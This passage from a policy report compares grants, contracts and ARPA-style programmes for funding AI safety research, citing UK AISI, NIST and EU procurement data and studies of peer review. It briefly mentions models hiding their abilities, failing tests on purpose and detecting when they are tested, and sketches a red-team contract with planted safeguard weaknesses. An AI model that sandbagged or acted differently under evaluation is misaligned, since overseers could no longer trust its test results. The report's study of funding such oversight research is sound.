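Both papers appeared about 14 months after the call opened and 7 months after the awards. That is faster than the 19 months that a 7-month award process and a year-long project would take, but researchers may have started some of the work before they had the money, and the first papers to appear come from the fastest projects. Other projects will take much longer. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has a two-year grant for five researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them,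 so its full results may not arrive until 2028. Two papers from 60 projects are too few to judge the programme, and a fair assessment will probably have to wait until then.

### Can a call move scientists to a new topic?

Funders that open calls on AI safety usually hope to attract people who would otherwise work on something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, using NIH competitions on topics the agency chose. Myers compared the text of these calls with scientists' earlier work, then looked at how the funding on offer and the distance between a call and a scientist's work affected who applied. Scientists strongly preferred calls close to what they already did, and even a slight change of direction required a large increase in expected funding.

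"Expected" is the important word, because most applicants win nothing. The average Alignment Project award was £450,000, and about 60 in 800 applicants won one:

£450,000 × 60/800 ≈ £34,000

If 300 people apply for 20 Systemic Safety Grants of £200,000, the average award per applicant is about £13,000, or perhaps three months of a junior researcher's salary and overheads. That gives a scientist who would need six months of reading to enter the field little reason to apply. People who already work in related areas can apply with little preparation, so they probably make up most of the applicants.

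The Alignment Project reached beyond the usual AI safety researchers. Bergemann and Morris are well-known economic theorists, and another award went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the training of AI systems more predictable. But the projects were close to the researchers' existing work. Bergemann and Morris brought tools they have used for decades, and Silverstein had already helped to invent the training method that the grant will test. A call that describes the problem in terms outsiders recognise can get this kind of help fairly cheaply, for much less than it would cost to persuade a chemist to become an alignment researcher.

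Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive than others, which may more than offset the extra cost of steering them. That result comes from American biomedicine, where the NIH dominates funding and scientists watch its calls closely. UK AISI has much less influence over researchers and competes with AI companies for them, so its cost of steering could well be higher.

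Six months of reading to enter a new field is reasonable for a scientist who expects to work in it for ten years, but hard to justify for a single 12-month grant. The lack of a second round therefore probably did the most harm among newcomers, the group the first round was most intended to attract.

### Long grants and short ones

The best-known evidence for long grants is the study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. During the period they studied, the charity appointed scientists for five years, was lenient at the first review, and gave those it dropped time to wind down. The economists compared 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s with others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on ordinary NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled the charity scientists' own.

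The appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. The charity's scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

Some of the 96% could come from things other than grant length. The charity's scientists also received more money, more freedom and a famous name on their CV. The charity picks people it expects to do brilliantly, and it may see promise that no publication record shows. The 96% therefore doesn't by itself show that UK AISI should replace its 12-month grants with five-year ones.

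*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey that tried to isolate the effect of grant length. It asked American academics how imaginary grants of randomly varied size and length would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks, but not academics without tenure. The effects were small overall, and when respondents had to choose, they much preferred more money to more time. Answers about imaginary grants may not match what people do with real ones, but the survey makes it less likely that length alone explains the charity's success.

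UK AISI should base the length of a grant on how quickly its results will go out of date. Someone trying to prove a theorem about AI oversight can be given a year or two, even though the attempt may fail, but a five-year grant makes no sense for measuring how well this year's models write malware. The 12-month Systemic grants were an awkward compromise. They took about nine months to set up, which is too long a wait for measurements of current models, and then gave newcomers only a year to learn the field and produce a result.

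### How well do reviewers choose?

Much of the delay before an award comes from careful selection, so it matters how good that selection is. Reviewers do seem to have some ability to predict which projects will produce more. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. After allowing for the applicant's past record, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer related patents.

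Much of that knowledge is about broad differences. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looking only at grants that reviewers had ranked in the top fifth. Within that group, where most funders have to make their hardest choices, the scores did very little to predict which projects would be most productive.

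Reviewers also disagree a lot. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 real applications. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, so the study could not test whether reviewers agree about bad proposals.

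*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) used the scores of 2,705 Australian proposals, both funded and rejected. The researchers repeatedly redrew the panel members' scores at random to see how much the results depended on who was on the panel. About 61% of proposals never won funding, 9% always did, and 29% won in some draws and lost in others. A panel could have rejected most of the unsuccessful proposals quickly, and even long discussion was unlikely to settle the ones whose results varied.

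UK AISI's figures also suggest that most of the selecting happens at the first sift. The Alignment Project's first sift cut over 800 applications to 101, and the later stage rejected 41 more.

### Drawing lots

Some funders now draw lots among mid-quality proposals instead of ranking them. Reviewers first reject the weak proposals and sometimes choose a few outstanding ones to fund outright. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. The British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022.

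*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants for New Zealand research grants awarded by lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% accepted a lottery and 37% opposed it. Winners liked the lottery more than losers did. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, which makes sense, since they still had to write one good enough to enter the draw.

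Any time saved is therefore mostly the funder's. There is much less evidence on whether projects chosen by lot do as well as those chosen by a panel, but the NIH results allow a rough guess at what UK AISI would have lost. If scores follow a bell curve, taking the best 60 of 101 proposals, rather than any 60, raises the average score by about 0.65 standard deviations. Using Li and Agha's figure for citations:

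0.65 × 15% ≈ 10%

So the final stage might have improved the winning projects by about a tenth. This figure is based on citations in medical research, so it is only a guide. The stage also improved the proposals, because staff helped applicants rewrite them. The gain is worthwhile if the delay does no harm. By the measure given at the start, a delay cancels out a 10% better chance of a useful answer if it cuts the chance of the answer arriving in time by about 9%, say from 0.60 to 0.55. A few months' delay could easily do that to a study of current models, but would hardly matter for a theorem.

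### Does fast selection mean poor selection?

One objection to fast funding is that a hurried funder will back bad projects. Fast Grants was a striking test of this. The economist Tyler Cowen, the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research. The application was meant to take under half an hour. They promised a decision within 48 hours, but later rounds took up to two weeks because they often needed a closer look at earlier results.

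In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the three founders report receiving 4,000 serious applications within a week. They raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, a success rate about the same as in UK AISI's calls. The money helped develop SalivaDirect, a cheap saliva test from Yale, and supported trials of existing drugs. Of the grant holders surveyed, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it sped them up by a few months.

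Fast Grants shows that a small team can review thousands of proposals in days and still find useful projects. It does not prove that quick decisions are as good as slow ones, because grant holders have good reason to praise their funder and no slow panel reviewed the same 4,000 applications for comparison. Together with the NIH and Australian studies, this is fairly strong evidence that a funder loses little by deciding quickly, as long as it still rejects weak proposals.

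The conditions also favoured speed because many applicants already ran laboratories that could start working on the virus within days, so they had few of the switching costs that Myers measured. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a group that already has computers, staff and access to models and wants to try a new experiment. A quick decision would help such a group a lot, but it would do less for an economist who has to hire two people before starting.

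A bad grant also causes more trouble for a public body than for a private fund, because the public body has to explain to auditors and MPs why it gave £200,000 to a project that failed. It needs to check that the applicant exists, can handle the money and has no serious conflict of interest. But those checks take days or weeks if somebody is ready to do them, and small grants limit the loss. Finding competent reviewers at short notice is harder. UK AISI used more than 150 reviewers for its 20 Systemic grants, and could ask a couple of dozen of them to stay available through the year, so that a good proposal in March wouldn't have to wait for an autumn call.

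## When is a contract better than a grant?

A contract is better when a public AI safety body knows what it needs to find out and by when, and its staff could tell a good answer from a bad one. A grant, even one decided within 48 hours, leaves the researcher free to answer a different question from the one the funder had in mind. UK AISI has chosen some contractors within two weeks of the bid deadline, despite government purchasing's reputation for being slow.

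### What a contract adds, and what it costs

In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed UK AISI, hired an American security firm called Pattern Labs to attack the safeguards of AI models. DSIT (2024) put the price at £459,875 and listed what the firm might produce: reports on new attacks and how to stop them, working code for both, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. PublicTechnology reported that Pattern Labs had to spend the first month agreeing a plan with UK AISI's researchers, then deliver results continuously and meet a researcher every week. The contract ran for six months, and UK AISI could extend it by three.

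A grant holder could do all of this but would not have to. Acceptance tests, which decide whether a contractor gets paid, are hard to write for research because nobody can promise to find a flaw that may not exist. But a contractor can promise to deliver code that the buyer's staff can run themselves, and to show that each attack succeeds in, say, 8 of 10 attempts. In a £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology evaluations, UK AISI asked for deliverables it could check, including test questions, rubrics for grading the answers, and scores from human experts for comparison. Staff can check a rubric by asking two experts to grade the same answers and measuring how often they agree.

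A contract can also settle who owns the results and who may publish them. Grant holders normally keep their results and publish when they are ready. This is a problem when the result is a test, because a company that has seen the questions can train its next model to pass. In 2025, the EU's AI Office used the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice to ask outside evaluators for new evaluation tools "that are private to the Commission". Academics need publications to get jobs, so a complete ban on publishing would deter many of them. A body can often get enough secrecy by withholding the test questions and delaying publication until the company has fixed any flaws the researchers found.

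The drawback of this control is that the body gets an answer only to the question it wrote down, often months before the work begins. PublicTechnology reported that the systems Pattern Labs would attack included Meta's Llama 2, but Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, before bids for the contract closed. The month of planning gave both sides a chance to update the list, but specifying "the most capable models available on the day of testing" would have been safer. The problem of incomplete contracts makes bigger changes of plan difficult, which is a reason to keep the work in-house.

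### Buying from a list of approved suppliers

An ordinary public tender is slow partly because officials have to check that each bidder is competent and then agree terms with the winner. Under a framework agreement, the government does most of this once. It approves a group of suppliers, they accept standard terms, and public bodies can then ask the group for bids. Many frameworks close their list at the start, but a UK "dynamic market" must let new suppliers join at any time, according to the government's *Guidance: Dynamic Markets*.

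UK AISI has bought much of its outside research through an open list of this kind, run by the Government Commercial Agency (GCA) for AI services. According to GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, officials filter the list by what they need and invite every supplier that matches. They must use the filtered list within two working days because new firms may join at any time.

A contract can be awarded very quickly. In late 2025 UK AISI wanted methods for spotting and monitoring the risks of using advanced AI in power, transport and other critical infrastructure. Bids closed on 5 December, and RAND Europe, a research institute, won the £348,959 contract on 19 December (DSIT, 2026). Work began on 5 January 2026 and was due to end on 6 July. The same route took 103 days for Pattern Labs, but bids for that contract closed four weeks before a general election, which may explain some of the wait.

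An approved list can still attract many bidders. UK AISI received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, when it sought a research partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won the contract, worth up to £5 million. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%.

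At the other extreme, UK AISI sometimes awards contracts without competition. Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* records a single bid, from Turing Innovations, and the official explanation that only this firm could supply the service. The work cost £160,750 and ran from February to May 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). A direct award saves weeks, but it leaves the body with no rival bid to compare on price or method.

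UK AISI has also paid firms to do some of the commissioning. In October 2024, 12 days after bids closed, it hired the company Smarter Society to run a fund for outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) said the aim was to "massively increase" the number of tests UK AISI could use. The contract was worth £2.3 million, which presumably included payments to the people who built the tests. In December, UK AISI hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million to help find and engage more evaluation builders (DSIT, 2025). These arrangements partly address Cavanaugh and Camilleri's worry that commissioning takes up the time of scarce technical staff. A consultancy can handle invoices and contracts, but UK AISI staff still have to judge whether a test measures something dangerous.

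Both contracts ended on 31 March 2025, the last working day of the government's financial year. Capgemini had barely 100 days to do its work. If a body's money expires in March, it will be tempted to buy whatever research a supplier can finish by then, which may not be the research it most needs.

### Faster forms of agreement in the United States

The US centre buys research through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 22 April 2025, NIST gave firms 17 days to bid for work on chemical and biological tests, in a call titled *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). It amended the call several times and extended the deadline, apparently to 17 June. Meanwhile, it warned bidders that it still lacked approvals under a presidential cost-cutting order, might have to cancel, and would not refund their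 bidding costs. NIST chose five suppliers on 14 August, 114 days after the first call.

NIST signed basic ordering agreements with suppliers including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and the consultancy Deloitte. These agreements set the terms for later orders without committing NIST to place any. They last one year, can be extended for up to four more, and have a ceiling of $3 million. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* records only $331,800 in commitments to SecureBio. NIST can now order a test from suppliers it has already vetted, but they can't hire a biologist based on orders that may never come.

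For cyber evaluations, NIST used its existing pool of cybersecurity suppliers. HigherGov (2025), which tracks American contracts, lists a one-year order worth up to $2.1 million that NIST placed with Analygence in September 2025. NIST restricted the competition to small businesses and got two bids. It pays by the hour, so it bears the risk of delay.

Newcomers can find contracting hard to enter. In March 2025, NIST gave firms ten days to describe their ability to test how well AI does AI research (NIST, 2025). It warned that registering as a federal supplier, required before bidding, could take several weeks.

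Congress has allowed some agencies to avoid most procurement rules by using "other transactions", agreements that are neither standard contracts nor grants. The two sides can negotiate terms such as accounting requirements and who owns the results, which attracts companies that don't want to change their accounting systems for one government customer. Negotiation also takes time. DARPA, the US defence research agency, attached a model agreement to a call for protein research so that applicants could see the likely terms before applying.

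A commercial solutions opening saves time at the application stage because the agency describes a problem and firms pitch solutions in a short paper. The Department of the Air Force's *X21.2 SBIR Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2021) limited the technical proposal for one topic, on cheap airframes, to 15 pages, with an optional slide deck. This kind of contract would suit a safety body that can describe its problem, such as detecting when a model hides its abilities, but doesn't know who might solve it.

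The US government also uses federally funded research and development centres. Each works for a government sponsor under a long contract, and the sponsor can give it new tasks without a fresh competition. The non-profit MITRE has run one on cybersecurity for NIST since 2014, and MITRE (2024) announced its renewal until 2029. In December 2025, NIST also chose MITRE to run two new AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks, as MITRE (2025) reported. A standing contractor can start quickly because it already knows its sponsor and can handle sensitive material. But a sponsor that has used the same contractor for a decade may not notice what others could do better.

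### The EU's tender

The EU AI Office put most of its needs into a single tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth was for software and computing infrastructure to run tests.

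For each risk, contractors would hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of capability should cause alarm. They would then build private tests, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing models. The Commission also wanted regular briefings and the option to order extra work, such as attacks on a new model. That option matters most for speed, because the Commission can use it for models that didn't exist when it wrote the tender.

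The tender was open by mid-July 2025, with bids due on 25 August (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). On 2 February 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced that its consortium had won the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The process took over six months from call to announcement, about as long as the Alignment Project took to award its grants. That left six months to prepare before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin.

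FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with three more organisations as subcontractors. The lot was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the work will last three years. An equal split would give each of the six organisations:

€1.8 million ÷ 3 years ÷ 6 = €100,000 a year

That pays for about one researcher each, which seems very little for preparing a regulator to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, even if the consortium can reuse its members' existing tests.

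The post's author, who runs a procurement company, argues that the usual winners of EU tenders know the paperwork so well that they "win by default" despite lacking AI expertise. The win by FAR.AI, which specialises in AI safety, is evidence against this. The claim fits the sociotechnical lot a little better, since that went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, but Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for AI companies.

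A more serious problem is that there are so few specialists. SecureBio (2026) noted that the EU work was its second major government contract of this kind, after the American one. If two governments buy biological tests from the same organisation and both tests miss the same danger, the matching results will look more reassuring than they should.

### Contract dates compared with grant dates

| Work and supplier | Bids due | Award | Days | Planned end |
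|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards, Pattern Labs | 6 June 2024 | 17 September 2024 | 103 | June 2025, with extension |
| Evaluation fund, Smarter Society | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 12 | March 2025 |
| Engaging evaluation builders, Capgemini | 12 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 37 | March 2025 |
| Chemical and biological tests, five US suppliers | 17 June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 58 | August 2026, renewable |
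| CBRN tests for the EU, FAR.AI and partners | 25 August 2025 | announced 2 February 2026 | 161 | about early 2029 |
| Infrastructure risks, RAND Europe | 5 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 14 | July 2026 |

RAND Europe's contract was due to finish seven months after bids closed. The Challenge Fund's timetable implied about 15 months from an applicant's first form to the end of a year-long project. The table understates how long the contract took, because it leaves out the time officials needed to write a specification and wait for bids. If that took two months, the contract's total would be nine months.

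Much of the difference comes from the length of the work, which was six months for RAND Europe and twelve for a typical grant. A funder could close part of the gap by offering six-month grants. But contracts also let the buyer ask for results along the way, as UK AISI did with Pattern Labs, and use them long before the contract ends.

### How tightly should the buyer specify the work?

The US Air Force's experience suggests that a buyer can specify too much. Through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), it pays small firms for early-stage technology. For years it set very specific topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

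*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and proposals were funded in rank order until the budget ran out. Firms just above the cutoff should closely resemble firms just below it, so if the winners do better afterwards, the award is probably the reason. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

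| Effect of winning on a firm's chance of | Open competition | Named topic |
|---|---|---|
| a later defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | no positive effect |
| venture capital investment | +12 points | no positive effect |
| a patent | +8.9 points | no positive effect |

About 17% of firms in the sample won a later defence contract, so 11.4 percentage points is a large effect. The open awards were also smaller and shorter, at about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for named-topic awards. Winning a named-topic award made firms more likely to win more SBIR awards, but the Air Force didn't want firms that depended on the programme.

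There is a strong case that openness itself helped, beyond any effect of attracting better applicants. The open competitions drew younger firms, and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, but the difference persisted among the 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. Named topics with looser wording also led to more patenting than tightly worded ones.

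It is less clear that a safety body should copy the Air Force. Howell and colleagues measured firms' outcomes after the award, including later defence contracts, which could be for an unrelated technology. A study that correctly shows ministers they should not trust a safeguard may lead to no patent, investor or further contract, so it would count as a failure by these measures.

The Air Force also gained because firms found military uses for products they already had for private customers. Some AI evaluators are in a similar position. Pattern Labs told potential customers that it helped AI labs "push the frontier of technology" with confidence in their security. A safety body might well learn of a useful tool from such a firm. But hardly anyone sells proofs about AI oversight, so an open call to companies would do little for that kind of research.

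Finally, the Air Force's narrow topics often specified the solution, whereas a safety body can specify a question and leave the method open. UK AISI did roughly this in its Pattern Labs contract. It chose the general target and the kinds of output, and the firm looked for attacks. The Air Force study didn't test this arrangement, but its results are no reason to avoid it. Howell's earlier research found strong benefits from SBIR awards at the US Department of Energy, whose topics were looser than the Air Force's. The Air Force now aims to spend 80% of its SBIR budget on open competitions, but a safety body with urgent questions should probably spend most of its contract budget on those questions and keep a smaller share for unexpected suggestions.

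### One question, written both ways

Suppose a body needs to know whether the safeguard on a new AI model would stop skilled attackers from using it to plan cyber-attacks. It has £460,000, about the price of the Pattern Labs contract. As a grant call, the question might read:

*We invite proposals to improve understanding of how AI safeguards withstand skilled attackers. Grants of up to £200,000 will last 12 months. Applicants should propose their own methods and choose which models to study.*

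As a contract, it might read:

*Over 12 weeks, the supplier will spend at least 2,000 hours trying to make the named model complete 20 forbidden tasks. It will use people who have broken commercial safeguards before. It will log every attempt, report any serious weakness within 24 hours, and supply code that reproduces each successful attack. We will also test the supplier on a copy of the safeguard in which our staff have hidden ten weaknesses. We will accept the work if the supplier finds at least eight.*

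The 2,000 hours would keep four or five people busy full-time. In this case the specification should name the model, because ministers are making a decision about it.

| | Grant call | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | about three projects of £150,000 | one team attacking one safeguard |
| First useful finding | perhaps 9–12 months after the call | perhaps 2–4 months, using an approved list |
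| Likely result | papers on why safeguards fail, perhaps a new type of attack | working attacks, or a record of failed ones |
| Main gap | nobody may test this safeguard | little explanation of why an attack works |

The hidden weaknesses matter most if the supplier finds nothing wrong with the real safeguard. Suppose the body's staff thought beforehand that there was a 70% chance of a weakness that skilled attackers could find. A team that finds 8 of the 10 hidden weaknesses would presumably have an 80% chance of finding a real one. If it reports nothing, the chance that a weakness remains is:

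(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 32%

A careless team that would find only 3 in 10 weaknesses could write the same report, and the chance that a weakness remained would then be 62%. Without the planted weaknesses, ministers couldn't tell whether a careful or a careless team had written the report. The method is rough, since real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, and a team that finds 8 out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 45% to 97%. The body would also need the company's help to alter the safeguard, or would have to build a similar one on an open-weight model.

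The body should choose the contract for a decision due in six months. If the supplier breaks the safeguard, the company can start on a fix while the testing continues. Once the fix is in place, the body could give the attack logs to researchers and open a grant call on why those attacks worked. The grant holders would then not have to spend their first few months finding attacks to study.

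## What is the evidence that ARPA-style programme management works?

The evidence is encouraging but thin, and most of the numbers come from ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy research for the US government. Since 2009 it has let its programme managers overrule outside reviewers. The projects they backed against the reviewers' scores have done about as well as the rest, and ARPA-E's grant holders patent more than those of similar funders. Nobody has shown that the ARPA model produces more breakthroughs than other ways of spending the same money.

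A public AI safety body might want an ARPA-style programme when it can state a problem but can't write the specification that a contract needs. For example, it may want a reliable way to tell when a model is failing a test on purpose, but not know which of five techniques will work. The programme can fund all five and drop the ones that perform poorly.

### The four elements

The US Defense Department set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to help the country avoid further technological surprises. The agency became DARPA in 1972, and by 2018 it was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 programme managers. Its best-known successes are the internet and GPS. The US has since named agencies for intelligence (IARPA), energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H) after it, and ARIA is the British version.

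*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four elements of the model. The agency can hire outside civil service rules and negotiate unusual contracts. Its managers design their own programmes, choose projects by their own judgement, and keep steering projects after funding them. Azoulay and colleagues suspect these elements work best together. That seems right, since a manager who can pick risky projects but can't stop them will waste a lot of money.

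DARPA has changed its methods several times. In the 1960s and 1990s it issued broad calls for proposals and backed good people. Under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s, it relied much more on stage gates. A government that says it wants to copy DARPA could therefore mean quite different things.

### One programme from start to finish

A new manager at ARPA-E usually gets a three-year term and spends up to 18 months of it designing a programme. They talk to researchers and companies, hold workshops, and look for gaps left by other funders. Then they defend the plan before colleagues whose job is to criticise it. Several former managers told the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. At DARPA, managers must also answer Heilmeier's list of questions, such as "What are you trying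 to do?" and "Who cares?" Adam Russell, an anthropologist who spent 11 years at ARPA agencies, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology (2023) that managers often need months to answer them credibly.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes a 2010 ARPA-E programme on batteries for electric cars. Battery systems then cost $800–1,200 per kilowatt-hour. The programme had $35 million and asked for designs that could lower this to $250 and store at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram. ARPA-E chose 9 of 74 full proposals. The projects took different approaches, including new anode materials, cheaper manufacturing and batteries without lithium, so a single technical problem was unlikely to make them all fail.

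Outside experts score every full proposal, and the applicants can reply to their comments. The manager reads all of this and recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency makes the final decision, but nearly always agrees. The manager and researchers then negotiate milestones, some of which are stage gates.

ARPA-E's managers adjusted projects far more often than they ended them, despite ARPA managers' reputation for ruthlessness. Every quarter they rate each project green, yellow or red. According to *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment of the agency, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained $200,000 and half a year. ARPA-E stopped only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%.

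The ratings also suggest why a manager needs some freedom over when to stop a project. A project rated red was still red the next quarter 66% of the time, so cancelling every project at its first red rating would have stopped many that were about to improve. A project might have been rated red only because the researchers lost a few months while their leader was ill.

A manager who serves a three-year term and spends 18 months designing a programme will leave before its three-year projects end, so someone else must take them over. About 70% of projects had at least one change of manager. The National Academies found no sign that these changes harmed the projects, perhaps because contractors with technical knowledge stay on through the handover.

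### Two proposals and one budget

Suppose a manager has money for one more project, and three reviewers have scored two proposals out of 5.

| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposal B | 5, 5, 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 5 |

A funder that ranks projects by average score picks A. An ARPA-style manager may pick B, but first has to find out why one reviewer gave it a 1, because the average doesn't show the reason. That reviewer may work in a different field and have missed the point. Or they may be the only one of the three who understood the mathematics, in which case B is a bad project that the other two overrated.

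The manager then has to justify the choice to the agency's leaders, and can limit the damage if it turns out to be wrong. Say B asks for £1 million, and the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that the critic is right and the method can't work. Six months of experiments costing £150,000 would settle it. (All these figures are invented.) The expected loss from a failed method is:

without a stage gate: 0.4 × £1 million = £400,000

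with a stage gate after six months: 0.4 × £150,000 = £60,000

The gate makes B a reasonable bet. An ordinary grant panel often can't make that bet, because it meets once and has no say over the project afterwards.

### How the disputed projects turned out

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could work out which funded projects would have lost under a strict ranking. They used 1,216 proposals submitted from 2009 to 2015. If a programme had funded nine projects, for example, they counted any funded project outside the nine proposals with the highest average scores as the manager's own choice.

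Of the 165 completed projects, 55% had review scores below the cutoff. If managers had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been nearer 69%. Reviewers therefore had some influence, but much less than at most public funders.

Managers favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly. When Goldstein and Kearney looked at the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest score raised the chance of funding by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score had no detectable effect. By their estimates, proposal B would be about 8 percentage points more likely than proposal A to be funded.

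They then compared the low-scoring projects with the other funded projects, controlling for programme, type of organisation and award size. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | All 165 projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
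| Investment, a new company or similar | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the ranges are wide enough that the study could have missed a 20-point drop in patent applications, which would be serious. Projects whose lowest score was especially low, like proposal B, were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output. Of 15 comparisons, only these two passed even a lenient test of significance. Chance alone would produce one or two such results, so these are only a reason for caution.

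The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, because the researchers could compare only projects that managers had chosen. The National Academies' committee therefore went too far in saying there was strong evidence that ARPA-E's choices did at least as well as choices based on reviewers' scores would have done.

Equal results also have two possible explanations. Managers may have spotted strengths that the scores didn't reflect. Or the scores may be poor predictors of which decent proposals will succeed, as the studies of NIH reviewers suggest, in which case a manager could do equally well by picking at random from the middle of the pile. Either explanation is a reason not to follow a ranking strictly, but only the first justifies paying an expert to choose, since a lottery would be cheaper.

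The evidence for steering projects after the award is somewhat better. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), by the same researchers, found that ARPA-E's managers changed projects often, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or budget was cut went on to produce less than others that ended up the same size. We would expect this if managers were cutting the right projects, but a cut can also disrupt a team that would otherwise have recovered.

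### Patents, papers and start-ups

ARPA-E belongs to the US Department of Energy, so researchers can compare it with two other parts of the same department. The Office of Science funds mainly basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds applied work. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives these figures:

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
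|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

Goldstein and Narayanamurti's *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* examined nearly 4,000 awards made from 2010 to 2015. ARPA-E's awards were larger and longer than those of the Office of Science. After allowing for this, the two published at the same rate, but ARPA-E still patented at a higher rate. The odds of an award producing both a paper and a patent were at least five times higher at ARPA-E.

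It is hard to know how much of this result is due to the managers. The three funders have different missions, and ARPA-E celebrates patents, so its managers may simply encourage researchers to file them. The result is also of limited use to a safety body, which would rarely measure its success in patents.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with more than 1,200 other young American clean-technology companies, including some that had applied to ARPA-E and narrowly missed out. The funded companies later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. The rejected applicants had no such advantage, so the difference is probably not just because unusually inventive companies apply to ARPA-E.

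The funded companies did no better commercially than similar ones. After the award, 52% raised venture capital, compared with 40% of other clean-technology start-ups, but they had been stronger beforehand. With only 25 companies, the results are compatible with anything from 30% less venture capital than similar firms to five times as much. The rejected applicants did much worse than either group.

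Goldstein and colleagues can't tell whether the awards helped the winners or whether managers picked companies that would have succeeded anyway. Over half of the winners already had venture capital, compared with 18% of rejected applicants, and over half already had a patent, compared with 38%. ARPA-E therefore doesn't seem to have focused on companies that others had overlooked, although private investors might still have refused to pay for the particular projects it funded.

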